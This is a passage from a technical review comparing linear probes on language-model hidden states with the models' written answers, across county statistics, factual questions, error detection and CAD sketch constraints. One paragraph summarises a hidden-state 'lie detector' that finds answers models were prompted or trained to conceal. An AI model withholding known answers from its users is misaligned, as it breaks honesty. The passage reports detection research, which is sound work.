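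A model trained to reason at length might do better, since it can combine several things it has learned about a county. One test compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B, the general-purpose model it was built from, on 500 places or companies per variable. To estimate mortgage arrears in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ used the national rate, the state average and the lasting effects of Hurricane Sandy. QwQ's answers had a median length of 1,767 tokens, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5.

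The extra text did not consistently improve the answers. QwQ did much better than Qwen 2.5 on the three county variables where Qwen 2.5 did worst. But a probe on Qwen 2.5's hidden states beat both models' written answers on most variables, though it had training labels, which neither model's prompt included. The experiment also did not include a probe on QwQ's hidden states after it finished reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning makes the hidden states more informative.

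### Regression on written answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, had earlier compared hidden states with direct answers on 41 tasks, from air pollution in European cities to taxi trips in parts of New York. They averaged and compressed the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B into 32 numbers, trained several kinds of model on them, and reported the best. Predictions from the hidden states had a lower error than the direct answers on 28 of the 29 tasks where Llama gave usable answers.

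Most of the apparent gap in this study comes from the labels fixing the scale of the predictions. The score is root mean squared error, which is high when answers are on the wrong scale, and any method with labels can avoid that by staying near the average. For taxi pick-ups in New York, the error is 3.23 for direct answers and 1.61 for hidden states, but always guessing the average gives 1.65. Across the 41 tasks, hidden states do better than the average in 29, often by very little, while direct answers do better than the average in only two.

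Li and colleagues also asked the language model which features of a place might matter for the target, had it rate each place on those features from 0 to 10, and trained a model on the ratings. With Llama, this gave a lower error than the hidden states in 18 tasks and a higher one in 23, so written answers to better-chosen questions did about as well as hidden states when both were combined with the same labels. *GeoReg* (2025) similarly used GPT-3.5 to suggest features, then fitted a linear regression with only three or five labelled regions. It predicted economic output, population and education in South Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia better than few-shot prompting did. *CityLens* (2025) likewise found that regression on features from vision-language models beat prompting those models for the value. In all these cases, the training step seems to matter at least as much as access to the hidden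 states.

Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether hidden states add information to ordinary data by deleting known values from their datasets and estimating them again. The baseline used the other statistics for the same place, such as population and unemployment. Adding 25 numbers compressed from the hidden states reduced the average error for US counties by 14 per cent, and estimates improved in all five datasets. As in the main negotiation results, the baseline left out the model's own answers, so adding those answers as text might have helped as much.

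### How many labels the probe needs

In the main test on US counties, the probe trains on roughly 2,500 true values, while the prompt contains none. Buckmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, still keeping states and regions apart. With 25 labels, the probe beats the model's text answers on most variables, and its mean rank correlation is 5 points higher. For many variables, a few dozen labels give the probe most of the accuracy it reaches with larger training sets.

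The gap grows more slowly. With the full training data, the mean gap over all 46 variables is about 18 points in the published scores, so most of it appears only after the first 25 labels. The prompt still has no labels in this comparison.

Earlier work also found a gap in classifying sentences. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) tested a compressed Llama 2 7B on 17 tasks, such as detecting irony in tweets and sentiment in financial news. With 100 labelled sentences, a probe on the last layer had a mean accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the model's own answers and 77 per cent for GPT-4 without examples. In most tasks, the probe needed no more than 60 to 75 labels per class to outperform GPT-4. The gap between the probe and Llama's own answers again varied by task. On financial news, Llama's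 answers were right 31 per cent of the time and the probe's 81 per cent, but on film reviews the figures were 89 and 90 per cent.

On six of the tasks, Buckmann and Hill compared few-shot prompts and probes using the same number of examples, two to five per class. The examples considerably improved the model's written answers on four tasks, and few-shot prompting was consistently better than the probe on two. Few-shot accuracy on those two seemed to level off by five examples per class, while a probe can use more.

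They also divided the gap into parts. If l₊ and l₋ are the logits for "Yes" and "No", and e is the final hidden state, the probe's log-odds can be written as

a₀ + a·e = (l₊ − l₋) + [c + (a₊ − 1)l₊ + (a₋ + 1)l₋] + r(e).

The first term is the model's own preference. The bracket corrects it using the same two logits, for example when the model is biased toward "Yes". The remainder r(e) uses directions in the hidden state that neither logit captures. A probe trained on the logits alone can learn only the correction, but in several tasks it still did much better than the model's own answers. The full probe did better still, so the correction and the remainder both contribute.

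Some of the 18-point advantage did not require Llama. Buckmann and Hill trained the same kind of regression on the outputs of two general-purpose sentence encoders. With 100 labels, these regressions reached 73 and 75 per cent, which was 11 to 13 points above Llama's unaided answers. Using Llama's hidden states instead added another 5 to 7 points.

With very few labels, a probe's accuracy depends heavily on what goes into the prompt. *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared three inputs on 11 classification tasks with GPT-J, an older open model: the bare text, the text with a template describing the task, and the text with both the template and one solved example per class. These are the mean accuracies for one of the paper's classifiers, a single-layer network.

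| Method | 4 labels per class | 8 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Probe, bare text | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| Probe, template | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| Probe, template and examples | 69.1 | 70.3 |

A probe on the bare text does worse than few-shot prompting at both sizes, while the probe with solved examples does better than few-shot prompting by about 6 points on average. That average is again misleading. At four labels per class, prompting is better on six of the 11 tasks, including film reviews, where it scores 92 per cent on one dataset and the best probe scores 77. The probe's lead comes from two tasks in which prompting does very badly. Prompting scores 23 per cent at judging attitudes to atheism, against the probe's 71, and 38 per cent at judging whether sentences are grammatical, against the probe's 69. On the other nine tasks, prompting is ahead by 1.6 points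 on average.

When probes and prompts use the same very small number of labels, probes are not generally better. They are better where the model's own answers are systematically wrong, and they keep improving with more labels after few-shot prompting has stopped improving.

### Estimating a variable without its labels

Buckmann and colleagues tried to estimate each variable without using any of its true values, which is one way to test whether these labels alone explain the gap.

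The researchers first trained a small neural network on the other variables in the same dataset. To predict mortgage arrears, for instance, the network learned from the hidden states and true values for population, income, rent and other variables, and was then given the hidden states from the prompts about arrears. This would work if the language model encoded all such numbers in the same way. The network usually did worse than the written answers, and a linear version gave similar results. Training on the same variable in other countries, such as using unemployment in the UK and Europe to predict unemployment in the US, also did worse than the written answers on average.

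*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It used linear probes to recover the size of numbers written in the prompt. R-squared was above 0.998 on artificial prompts with a fixed format, but fell to 0.51 on passages from scientific papers. The paper proposes that numbers with different roles in a sentence may occupy different subspaces of the hidden state, so a single linear probe can't read them all. If estimates of unemployment and of arrears are likewise stored in different directions, training a probe on one would do little to locate the other.

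Labels for larger areas transferred better. A probe trained on values for the 50 states and Washington, DC, then applied to counties, beat the written answers on most variables, and so did similar probes in Germany and the EU. The ranking for population was worse than chance.

In the more informative experiment, Buckmann and colleagues used Llama's written answers in place of the missing labels for the target variable and kept the true values for the other variables. The network trained on this mixture ranked places and companies better than the written answers did for almost every variable, by 7.2 points on average.

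A network can improve on the answers it learned from if Llama's errors vary haphazardly from one county to the next. Errors for counties with similar hidden states will then partly cancel, so a network that fits a smooth function will land closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Buckmann and colleagues limit the training to 20 passes through the data to keep the network from copying the errors. The method can't correct a mistake common to all the answers, because the network will learn that too.

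The probe gains 7.2 points without any true labels for the target variable, so its advantage over prompting cannot come only from training on those labels. The gain is larger than the 5 points from 25 true labels, and it is consistent with the 4-point gap that Burns and colleagues found without labels on yes-or-no questions. With full training data the probe gains 18 points, and true labels probably account for much of the difference.

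Even the 7.2-point gain may not come entirely from the hidden states, for two reasons. First, this experiment does not hold out whole states, so the network is trained on the true values of other variables for the same counties on which it is tested. Some of what it learns from income and rent could help it predict mortgage arrears. Second, the network's output is continuous, so it can separate counties to which Llama gave the same rounded figure, which can raise the rank correlation. Training on the written answers alone, with whole states held out for testing, would show how much of the gain comes from the hidden states of the target variable's own prompts.

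## Factual questions that a model answers wrongly

When a model names the wrong author of a book, its hidden states may still separate the right name from the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. A probe of the hidden states ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score they computed from the models' output probabilities. For some questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. They call this hidden knowledge. It is unclear how much of this knowledge a better prompt could bring out, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the prompts included none.

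### Counting correctly ranked pairs

A single reply is weak evidence of what a model has stored, since another wording or another sample might have produced a different one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many candidate answers to each question and let a scoring function S rate every candidate. The knowledge score for a question q is

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs),

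where each pair consists of a correct answer a and a plausible but incorrect answer ã. This is almost the AUC, computed separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

Take the question "Where is the Empire State Building located?", with two correct candidates, "NYC" and "New York City", and three incorrect ones, "Chicago", "Boston" and "Philadelphia". That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Suppose a scoring function orders the candidates, best first, as

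NYC, Chicago, Boston, Philadelphia, New York City.

"NYC" beats all three wrong answers and "New York City" beats none, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. Another function might order them as

Chicago, NYC, New York City, Boston, Philadelphia.

Each correct answer now ranks above two wrong ones, so K = 4/6 = 0.67. This ordering gets the higher score although its top answer is wrong, because K is higher when a function rates every phrasing of the correct answer highly. (An appendix to the paper gives 3/10 and 4/10 for these two orderings, but the paper's definition of K counts only the six correct–incorrect pairs.) A stricter score, K*, is 1 if a function ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

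### Scores from the output and from the hidden states

Gekhman and colleagues compare external scores, which may use only the model's token probabilities, with an internal score, which may use its hidden states. They tried three external scores. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) · P(a₂ | q, a₁) · … · P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

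Another takes the nth root of this product, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they are long. The third, P(True), uses a different prompt, which contains the question, a proposed answer, and an instruction to reply with the letter A if the answer is correct or B if it is incorrect. The score is the probability of A relative to B.

The internal score comes from a logistic-regression probe. The model processes the question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe converts the resulting hidden state into a probability that the candidate is correct.

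One example in the paper tests Gemma-2-9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
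| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. Yet the probe gives both correct answers a probability below one half, so it would label all six candidates as wrong if it were used as a classifier with the usual threshold.

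### How large the gap is

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its most probable answer. They also added the correct answer from the dataset if the model had not produced it. A separate language model then judged which answers were correct. In manual checks, this judge was more than 99 per cent accurate.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 comparisons, which covered four kinds of question for each of three models. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to raising K from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 48 per cent for Mistral-7B, but only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, gave a gap of 12.5 per cent.

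P(True) was the best external score in every case, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The probe's lead over the probability of generating an answer was considerably larger. So prompting Llama to check an answer elicits part of what looks hidden when it answers a question.

Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since a better probe might rank more pairs correctly. But their definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with the best possible external score, and they tried only three. A better external score would shrink the gap. They also trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, while P(True) used no labels. Their definition allows trained external scores, so a classifier trained on the three external scores with the same 4,000 labelled answers would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

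The wording of the P(True) prompt may also affect how well it performs. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. When the options were words such as "YES" and "NO", the difference between the two logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones nearly as well as a probe did. The probe's lead in AUC was 7.6 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. But when "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the ranking could reverse in larger models, and one 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03. *Inside-Out* also uses letters, though with the more natural assignment of A to "correct". Repeating P(True) with words would be an easy way to check whether the letters lowered its performance for Gemma and Mistral.

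Most of the failures that Villuri and colleagues found came instead from a badly placed threshold between "YES" and "NO". That can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves K unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also used a synthetic task that needed no stored facts, so a probe might well have a larger lead on questions about authors and spouses.

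### Whether the probe learned the facts itself

A probe trained on labelled answers could memorise facts from the labels and repeat them in the test. Its score would then be weak evidence about the language model.

Gekhman and colleagues chose types of questions whose answers are hard to guess. A probe could do well on questions about people's professions just by learning that some professions are common, but this wouldn't help with questions about their spouses. According to the main text, no subject or object appears in both the training and test questions, but the appendix describes narrower filters. These remove repeated questions and, when a fact links two people, prevent a training subject from being a test answer. With only those filters, the same record label or car maker could be the right answer in both sets, and a probe could learn that certain companies are often right.

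They therefore tested directly whether the training labels contained anything useful. They trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, and on the average of the model's input embeddings, which are the vectors it looks up before its first layer. These classifiers, some of them multilayer neural networks, fitted at least 95.6 per cent of the training labels but scored between 49.1 and 50.9 per cent on a balanced test set, which is about chance. The probe on hidden states scored 64.0 per cent.

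This is good evidence that the probe did not learn the answers from its labels. If a few companies had been the correct answer unusually often, the classifiers trained on words should have learned that pattern.

But the probe may have learned to use an answer's likelihood as one of its signals. Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on questions that the model answered correctly with its most probable answer, because they wanted it to learn the difference between right and wrong answers to one question, and not just whether the model knows the topic. That most probable answer served as the correct example. The incorrect example was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, so the correct example was usually the one that the model was more likely to generate. Likelihood can't be the only signal, since the probe ranks pairs better than the probability of generating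 an answer does. A trained combination of likelihood and P(True) might come closer to the probe's performance, which is another reason to want that comparison.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer by hand, and in 9 per cent of all questions the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate, although the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2 per cent on a stricter count, which requires that no sample was correct and that the model gives the added answer a probability below 1 per cent.

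Guessing would rarely achieve this, because the counts that Gekhman and colleagues give for their judge imply an average of more than 200 distinct candidates per question about spouses. The result could also reflect where the answers came from, since the added answer is a clean name from a database, while the wrong candidates are the model's own samples, some of them odd. The results from classifiers trained on words suggest that such differences are not easy to exploit, but adding wrong names from the same database would test this properly.

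The main objection to describing any of this as knowledge is that ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing one. To say who wrote an obscure book, a model has to find one name among all the names it could write, but it can rank that name above others with only a faint association between the name and the book. Gekhman and colleagues compare the difficulty of producing the name to having it on the tip of the tongue.

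Their choice of external scores answers this objection. P(True) also judges a supplied answer and doesn't require the model to produce one, yet it ranks fewer pairs correctly than the probe in all 12 comparisons, so the advantage of having the answer supplied can't account for the 40 per cent gap. They also point out that K compares candidates for the same question, so a probe that only detected whether the model was unsure about the topic would give no basis for ranking one name above another.

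The reply works for the average gap, but not for the answers that the model never produced. For those answers, the paper compares the probe with the probability of generating the answer, and doesn't report how often P(True) would also have ranked the correct name first. So the 9 per cent might mostly reflect the difference between recognising an answer and producing it, which a second prompt could partly overcome.

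Recognition is useful for finding out whether a model is withholding an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The adapted test presents a question with candidate answers and uses the model's hidden states to identify the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models could not answer and 0.25 by chance. Accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when prompts or training made models conceal answers. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a model, it fell to the level seen on questions the models could not answer. The test always supplies the right answer, so it can't show that a model could have produced it.

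### Choosing among samples with a probe

If a probe ranks answers better than the model's probabilities do, it should be able to pick a better answer from a set of samples. Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the 1,000 samples for each question. These are the percentages of questions where each method chose a correct answer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
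|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's usual answer (greedy decoding) | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

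The probe's average gain over the model's usual answer is 12 per cent in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the most probable sample gains 1.1 of those points without hidden states or labels. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best external score, so it's unclear how much of the rest requires a probe.

Gemma has the largest gap in K but the smallest gain here. A correct answer is chosen only if it scores above every wrong one, which is much harder than ranking a typical pair correctly. If the comparisons were independent, a correct answer would score above m wrong ones with probability K^m, so even a K of 0.95 would give only an 8 per cent chance against 50 wrong answers. The chance is higher in practice because the comparisons aren't independent, but a large rise in K can still leave the top choice unchanged.

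Adding the correct answer to the samples raises the probe's accuracy to 32.0 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues present this as an improvement that poor sampling prevents. A practical system could achieve it only if another method supplied the missing answers.

Orgad and colleagues ran an earlier version of this experiment with 30 samples per question, and accuracy rose on all three tasks. They also grouped the questions by how the model behaved across the samples. The probe helped little where the model was mostly right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups, including questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. Part of that gain comes from how they defined the group, because the most frequent answer there is always wrong. A random choice among the samples, which they also report, is a better baseline for such questions.

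### Reading the tokens that spell out the answer

A model usually gives its answer within a longer reply, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", so a researcher has to decide which token's hidden state to probe. Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards, which in this example means "Hartford". They used another language model to locate these tokens. For the comparison described earlier, with Mistral on TriviaQA, they probed the hidden state at the last exact answer token.

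The table of AUCs adds other probe positions, a second model and two more tasks. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The output-score column gives the best AUC among the logit-based scores and P(True) for each task.

| Model and task | Best output score | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token of the reply | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
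| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probing the exact answer instead of the last token raises the AUC in every row, by up to 18 points. Probing a poorly chosen position can hide a gap altogether. For Mistral on TriviaQA, for example, a probe on the last token does worse than the best output score.

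On factual questions, the gap is smaller for Llama (4 points) than for Mistral, as in *Inside-Out*. The gap is largest on Winobias, but the hidden state at the end of the question already predicts most of the errors there. An input-only baseline might also predict many of them, because a sentence's wording determines whether it goes against a stereotype.

The text of an answer is also worth checking, because it can indicate whether the answer is correct. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, then predicted which were correct from ten surface features such as length and format. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which surface features can detect. Short factual answers contain fewer such cues, and *Inside-Out* found that text classifiers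 performed at chance on them. However, the logits and P(True) in the comparison by Orgad and colleagues can't rule out these cues.

### Detectors that fail on a new dataset

An error detector would be much more useful if it worked on questions unlike those it had learned from. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truth, because the researchers scored each test by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so a detector that ranked everything backwards also counted as a success. When they subtracted the AUC of the best logit-based score, which needs no training, little transfer remained except that already mentioned, between tasks that call for similar skills.

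A probe may carry over to a new dataset because it detects the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this opinion from actual correctness. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged in a separate turn whether each answer was right. Correctness and judgement usually agree, so Lu looked at correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu then fitted a direction to correctness in one domain and tested it on these answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction favoured the wrong answers.

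Lu kept only confident judgements, and only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the study doesn't show how common such conflicts are. It does suggest that asking the model whether its answer is correct can often elicit what transfers between domains. The probe in *Inside-Out* must detect something more, because it beats P(True). But it was tested on the same four kinds of question it was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether what it adds would transfer to other kinds.

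Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose a related limit. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling a stored association, and that a false association looks much like a true one. A model that has linked "B58" with BMW would then process its wrong answer in nearly the same way as a right one. The Volvo question shows that a probe can sometimes distinguish wrong answers of this kind from right ones, but Orgad and colleagues found such errors hard to identify. Across four models, probes for identifying questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers.

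### Predicting success before the model answers

Before a model writes any of its answer, its hidden state at the end of the question can be used to predict whether the answer will be correct. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple probe in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model later answered correctly, did the same for those it answered wrongly, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its hidden state along it.

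The direction was fitted on TriviaQA and tested on other datasets with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two baselines were a logistic regression on an OpenAI text embedding of the question, trained on the same labels, and the model's confidence, stated as a percentage when prompted. The results are mean AUCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
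|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the question text predicts success slightly better than the hidden states do, so the probe's large lead over stated confidence there doesn't require access to the model. On new datasets, the hidden states predict success better than the text does, both on other factual questions and on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where the text baseline does worse than chance.

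The direction doesn't extend to GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps to solve, but this failure doesn't hold for arithmetic in general, so Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that the direction doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning is too broad. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain some information about whether the model succeeds on these problems, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

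The probe gave robust results with about 160 labeled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540. Some of the probe's success may come from predicting refusals, since Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those replies clustered at the low end of the direction. Asking the model directly sometimes works better than probing its hidden states. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success with an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

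A probe on the question could also work by detecting how hard the question is for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states. On full test sets, the other model's states usually did about as well as its own, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for maths. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, as one would expect if those layers retrieve facts that each model has stored differently.

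## Geometry and optimisation problems whose answer can be computed from the input

A language model doesn't need memorised facts to tell whether two lines in a drawing are parallel, because the prompt can contain their coordinates. Tasks like this make it easier to find the source of an elicitation gap, since researchers can train an ordinary classifier on the same coordinates and measure how well it does without a language model. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) did this with engineering sketches and eight models. Probes scored far above the models' answers. For the model with the fullest set of comparisons, though, a classifier trained on 400 labels without any language model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's answers and the probe.

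### Sketches written out as text

The sketches come from SketchGraphs, a public collection of drawings made in computer-aided design software. A designer draws lines, arcs and circles, and adds constraints between them, such as "these two lines are parallel", which the software maintains when someone changes the drawing. Liang and colleagues write each sketch as a list of entities with their types and numerical parameters, and leave the constraints out. The task is to name the constraint between two given entities. Seven of the eight labels are relations (coincident, parallel, perpendicular, tangent, equal, midpoint and concentric), and the eighth, "NoConstraint", covers pairs the designer left unconstrained.

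The coordinates don't fully determine the label. Two lines may be parallel only because each is perpendicular to a third, and if the designer added no constraint between those two, the correct label is "NoConstraint". This may be why no predictor in the study scores much above 0.7.

To build the probe, Liang and colleagues average the hidden states over each entity's tokens, join the two averages into one vector, and fit a regularised logistic regression with eight classes. They try eight layers and keep the best. The training data contain up to about 90,000 labelled pairs, and all pairs from one sketch stay in the same split. To get the model's prompted answer, they end the prompt with an unfinished line, `Constraint(Ei,Ej) =`, and take whichever of the eight labels has the most probable first token. They test both methods on the same 2,000 held-out pairs, 250 from each class.

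The probe uses the hidden states at the two entities, but the model's answer comes from the last token, so the model must also carry the relation to the end of the prompt. A probe on the last token would show whether it does, but Liang and colleagues don't report one.

### Answers that collapse onto one label

The scores are macro-F1, except in the last column, which averages the per-class accuracies that Liang and colleagues list.

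| Model | Probe | Answer | Calibrated answer | Accuracy of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 | 0.142 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.257 | 0.298 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | 0.380 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.152 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.265 | 19% |
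| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.239 | 22% |

The probes score between 0.683 and 0.725, and the prompted answers between 0.028 and 0.344. Probe scores also vary little from model to model, whereas the highest answer score is about 12 times the lowest.

Mistral chose "Coincident" for 99.8 per cent of pairs, and its macro-F1 of 0.028 is what a model would score by always giving that answer. Such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.125 on that class, hence an F1 of 2 × 0.125 / 1.125 = 0.22. Its F1 on the other seven classes is zero, so the average is 0.028. Random guessing would score 0.125, and four of the eight models fall below that, although only Mistral's accuracy is no better than chance. Macro-F1 therefore makes the gap look larger for models that use only a few labels.

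OLMo chose "NoConstraint" for 68 per cent of pairs. The five Qwen models correctly labelled 92 to 96 per cent of tangent pairs, but the four from the 2.5 series never correctly labelled a pair with an "equal" constraint. Only Qwen3.5-9B ever gave "Midpoint" correctly.

To measure how much of the gap comes from a preference for certain label words, Liang and colleagues gave each model ten prompts with no geometry in them and recorded the probability of each label. Qwen2.5-3B gave "Tangent" a probability of 37 per cent and "Concentric" half a per cent. They then corrected the scores on real pairs for these preferences. This procedure, called content-free calibration, needs no labelled examples. It improved every model, by an average of 0.09, but that is only about a sixth of the average gap. The remaining gaps range from 0.345 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.562 for Mistral.

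Scoring only the first token of each label might also distort the results. Liang and colleagues scored whole labels instead, and macro-F1 changed by less than 0.001, but they tested this on fine-tuned models that had already learned the labels.

### What each control rules out

A probe score of 0.7 has several possible explanations, some of them unrelated to what a model learned in training. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. Liang and colleagues use four baselines.

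The first is to permute the training labels at random and fit the probe again. The difference is called selectivity:

selectivity = F1(true labels) − F1(permuted labels).

It lies between 0.558 and 0.597, so the probes on permuted labels score about 0.12, which is chance.

The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019; a different Liang), which uses a more demanding version. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and the memorised tags also apply to test sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3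 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

Permuting labels one example at a time leaves no rule that connects the training pairs to the test pairs, so even a flexible probe should score near chance. High selectivity of this kind rules out a leak between training and test data, but the probe may still rely on something simpler than the relation, such as entity types. An arc and a line can be tangent but not parallel, so the types alone exclude several labels. A control closer to the original would assign one random label to each combination of types.

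*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help it reach an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly by detecting position. One control assigns a random label to each position, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the true labels within each position. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises structured controls, disputing the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

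The second control in the sketch study replaces each pretrained model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. Probes on these networks score 0.475 to 0.546, and pretraining adds 0.174 to 0.220. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 60 per cent of the probe's lead over chance remains when the language model is untrained. The pretraining gain may be slightly overstated, because Liang and colleagues score the random network at the layer that works best for the pretrained one.

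A random network can do this well because it still combines the numbers in the prompt in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can pick out the useful combinations. In another example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept a model's trained input vectors, randomised all its layers, and could still predict the location of places from the last layer with an R-squared of about 0.38. That paper re-randomised each model 100 times to get a distribution of scores. Liang and colleagues used one random network per architecture, so their confidence intervals don't cover variation between random networks.

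In a second task, a probe predicts whether a whole sketch has too few constraints, too many, or just enough to fix its shape. Pretrained models score 0.718 to 0.739, higher than for pairs, but random networks score 0.676 to 0.690, so pretraining adds only about 0.05 at most. The labels are also rough, because they come from a simple count that can be wrong when one constraint repeats another.

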